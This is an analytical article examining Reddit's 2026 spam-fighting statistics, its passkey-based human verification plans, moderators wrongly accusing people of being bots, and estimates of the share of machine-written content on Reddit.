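| Measure | Reddit's figure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Spam views blocked | Up to 23 million a day | The average day |
| Spam posts and comments caught | About 25,000 "net new" a day | The total |
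| Inauthentic votes revoked | Nearly 2 million a day | How many others still count |
| Automated accounts removed | 100,000 a day | How many had posted anything |
| Users' exposure to spam | Down 20% in January to March | The period of comparison |

Huffman wrote "up to" 25,000 in his post, according to PPC Land, but several later articles left out "up to". Reddit described the 25,000 posts and comments as "net new" in its July announcement, which Open Magazine's *Algorithm against Algorithm* quotes. This most likely means that the older systems would have missed them. Engadget and others present the 25,000 as everything the automated systems catch, which would make the total look smaller than it is.

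News outlets disagree about the period the 20% fall covers. Engadget compares the first quarter of 2026 with the previous three months, as does InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Social Media Today and a Bloomberg story in The Star compare it with the same quarter a year earlier. The period remains uncertain, and it matters because a 20% fall every quarter would amount to 59% in a year.

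The number of blocked views looks smaller relative to Reddit's size. More than 130 million people use the site each day, according to Van der Sar in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. Blocking 23 million views a day spares the average user one piece of spam every five or six days. At 9.3 cents per account, spammers could replace all 100,000 accounts removed each day for only $9,300.

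Reddit attributes the higher catch to better tools and says there has been no meaningful increase in spam. Social Media Today reads the 23 million as a sign of a significant increase in inauthentic activity. The number caught can't show which is right, because better tools and more spam would both raise it. Suppose Reddit used to catch 40,000 of 100,000 spam posts a day and now catches 60,000. If the amount of spam has not changed, the number it misses has fallen from 60,000 to 40,000. If Reddit still catches 40%, there are now 150,000 spam posts a day, and it misses 90,000.

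The fall in exposure supports Reddit's explanation, but the count of spam that users saw leaves out any that nobody recognised, unless Reddit estimates it from random samples. Reddit does not publish the share of spam its filters miss. The closest thing to an outside test is the Zurich experiment, in which the filters caught 21 of 34 accounts and missed the other 13 (38%). The experiment predates the 2026 tools, and its accounts did not advertise anything, so the current miss rate for spammers could be quite different.

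Reddit also has a commercial reason to choose flattering numbers. It markets its users' posts as real human opinion, both to advertisers and to the AI companies that license them. Its advertising revenue was $625 million in the first quarter of 2026.

### Labelled bots and human verification

Most of the useful bots on Reddit are programs that moderators have written to help run their forums, Huffman told investors in an April 2026 call (Reddit, 2026). Reddit is moving these bots to its own developer platform and marking permitted automation with an "App" label. Once the useful bots are labelled, Reddit can treat other automated accounts, including spammers' bots, more harshly without breaking the moderators' tools.

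Accounts that look automated may also have to show that a person is behind them. Huffman prefers passkeys for this, which let users log in by looking at a phone or touching a fingerprint sensor or security key. He described them as probably the lightest form of human verification and the one most acceptable to users.

A passkey shows at most that someone was present at the moment of the check. Fluent text does not help anyone pass, but a person who passes can then paste in generated comments all day. Verification mainly makes accounts more expensive. If a worker earning $3 an hour needs a minute for each check, verifying an account costs 5 cents, about half the price of a new account. Repeated checks, or a limit on how many accounts one device can confirm, would raise that cost considerably.

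Verification also raises privacy objections. OECD's *Reddit Plans Biometric Verification to Combat AI Bots* (2026), a collection of news summaries, mentions such concerns but found no actual harm. With a passkey, the user's device checks the face or fingerprint and the site receives only a cryptographic confirmation, so "biometric verification" makes the plan sound more intrusive than it is. Requiring an identity document would be much more intrusive. Many people use Reddit to describe illnesses, debts or family troubles they would not discuss under their own names, and Huffman has defended pseudonyms for this reason. Even a light check may put some of them off, because they have to trust the company's description of what it collects.

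### People mistaken for machines

Stricter moderation inevitably affects some honest users. Gilbert reports that members of r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse one another of being bots or using AI. The forum does get bots, but the accused are rarely bots. They are often people with expertise, and one was a famous historian who had taken part in the forum for years.

Gilbert finds that accusations of posting machine-written text are often aimed at people learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and at people with disabilities. Formal or slightly unusual prose can look machine-written to a suspicious reader, and someone writing in a second language may also have used a model to correct the grammar. Gilbert writes from experience on one forum and gives no counts, so the size of the problem elsewhere is unknown. Text detectors can have the same bias, so a moderator who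 uses one to check a member's accusation may repeat the mistake.

The moderators of r/AskHistorians remove all public accusations, and admit that they sometimes mistake real people for bots and ban them. Their rules allow some uses of AI and let people appeal, which reduces the harm but doesn't undo it. Gilbert has seen people leave the community after the moderators falsely accused them. No platform counts this loss as a harm of fighting spam. It hurts small communities most, because they may depend on a few knowledgeable members.

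The r/AskHistorians moderators, who used to spend their time judging whether an answer showed expertise, must now also judge whether a person wrote it. This leaves them less time to check historical accuracy.

A forum can avoid some of these mistakes by acting on what an account does. A member accused of posting the same link nine times can respond to that specific claim, but nobody can easily prove they wrote a paragraph without help.

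### How much of Reddit is machine-written

Gilbert cites estimates that about 16% of the internet is AI-generated, with up to 40% on LinkedIn and around 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia. The 16% figure comes from GPTZero, which sells text detectors and benefits when people worry about machine-written text.

The estimates depend on how accurate the detectors are. Suppose a detector flags 5% of all texts on a site, and it catches 90% of machine-written texts but wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The true share of machine-written texts is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. Errors of this size would not explain the difference between Reddit and LinkedIn, but they make "around 5%" a rough figure. Detectors need fairly long texts, so the estimates are a poor guide to one-line comments.

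Gilbert credits volunteer moderators with much of the difference. They probably contribute, since they remove generated posts that LinkedIn would leave up. But people also write on LinkedIn to impress employers and customers, which gives them more reason to have a model polish their posts. The percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

They also don't measure spam, because spam may come from a template or a paid writer, and many machine-written posts advertise nothing. If 5% of Reddit's comments were machine-written and a tenth of those advertised something, generated spam would make up 0.5% of all comments. If half did, it would make up 2.5%. No published figure shows which is closer to the truth. An estimate based on comments still online would also miss those that filters and moderators had already deleted, so a low share could mean that few spammers tried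 or that most of them failed.
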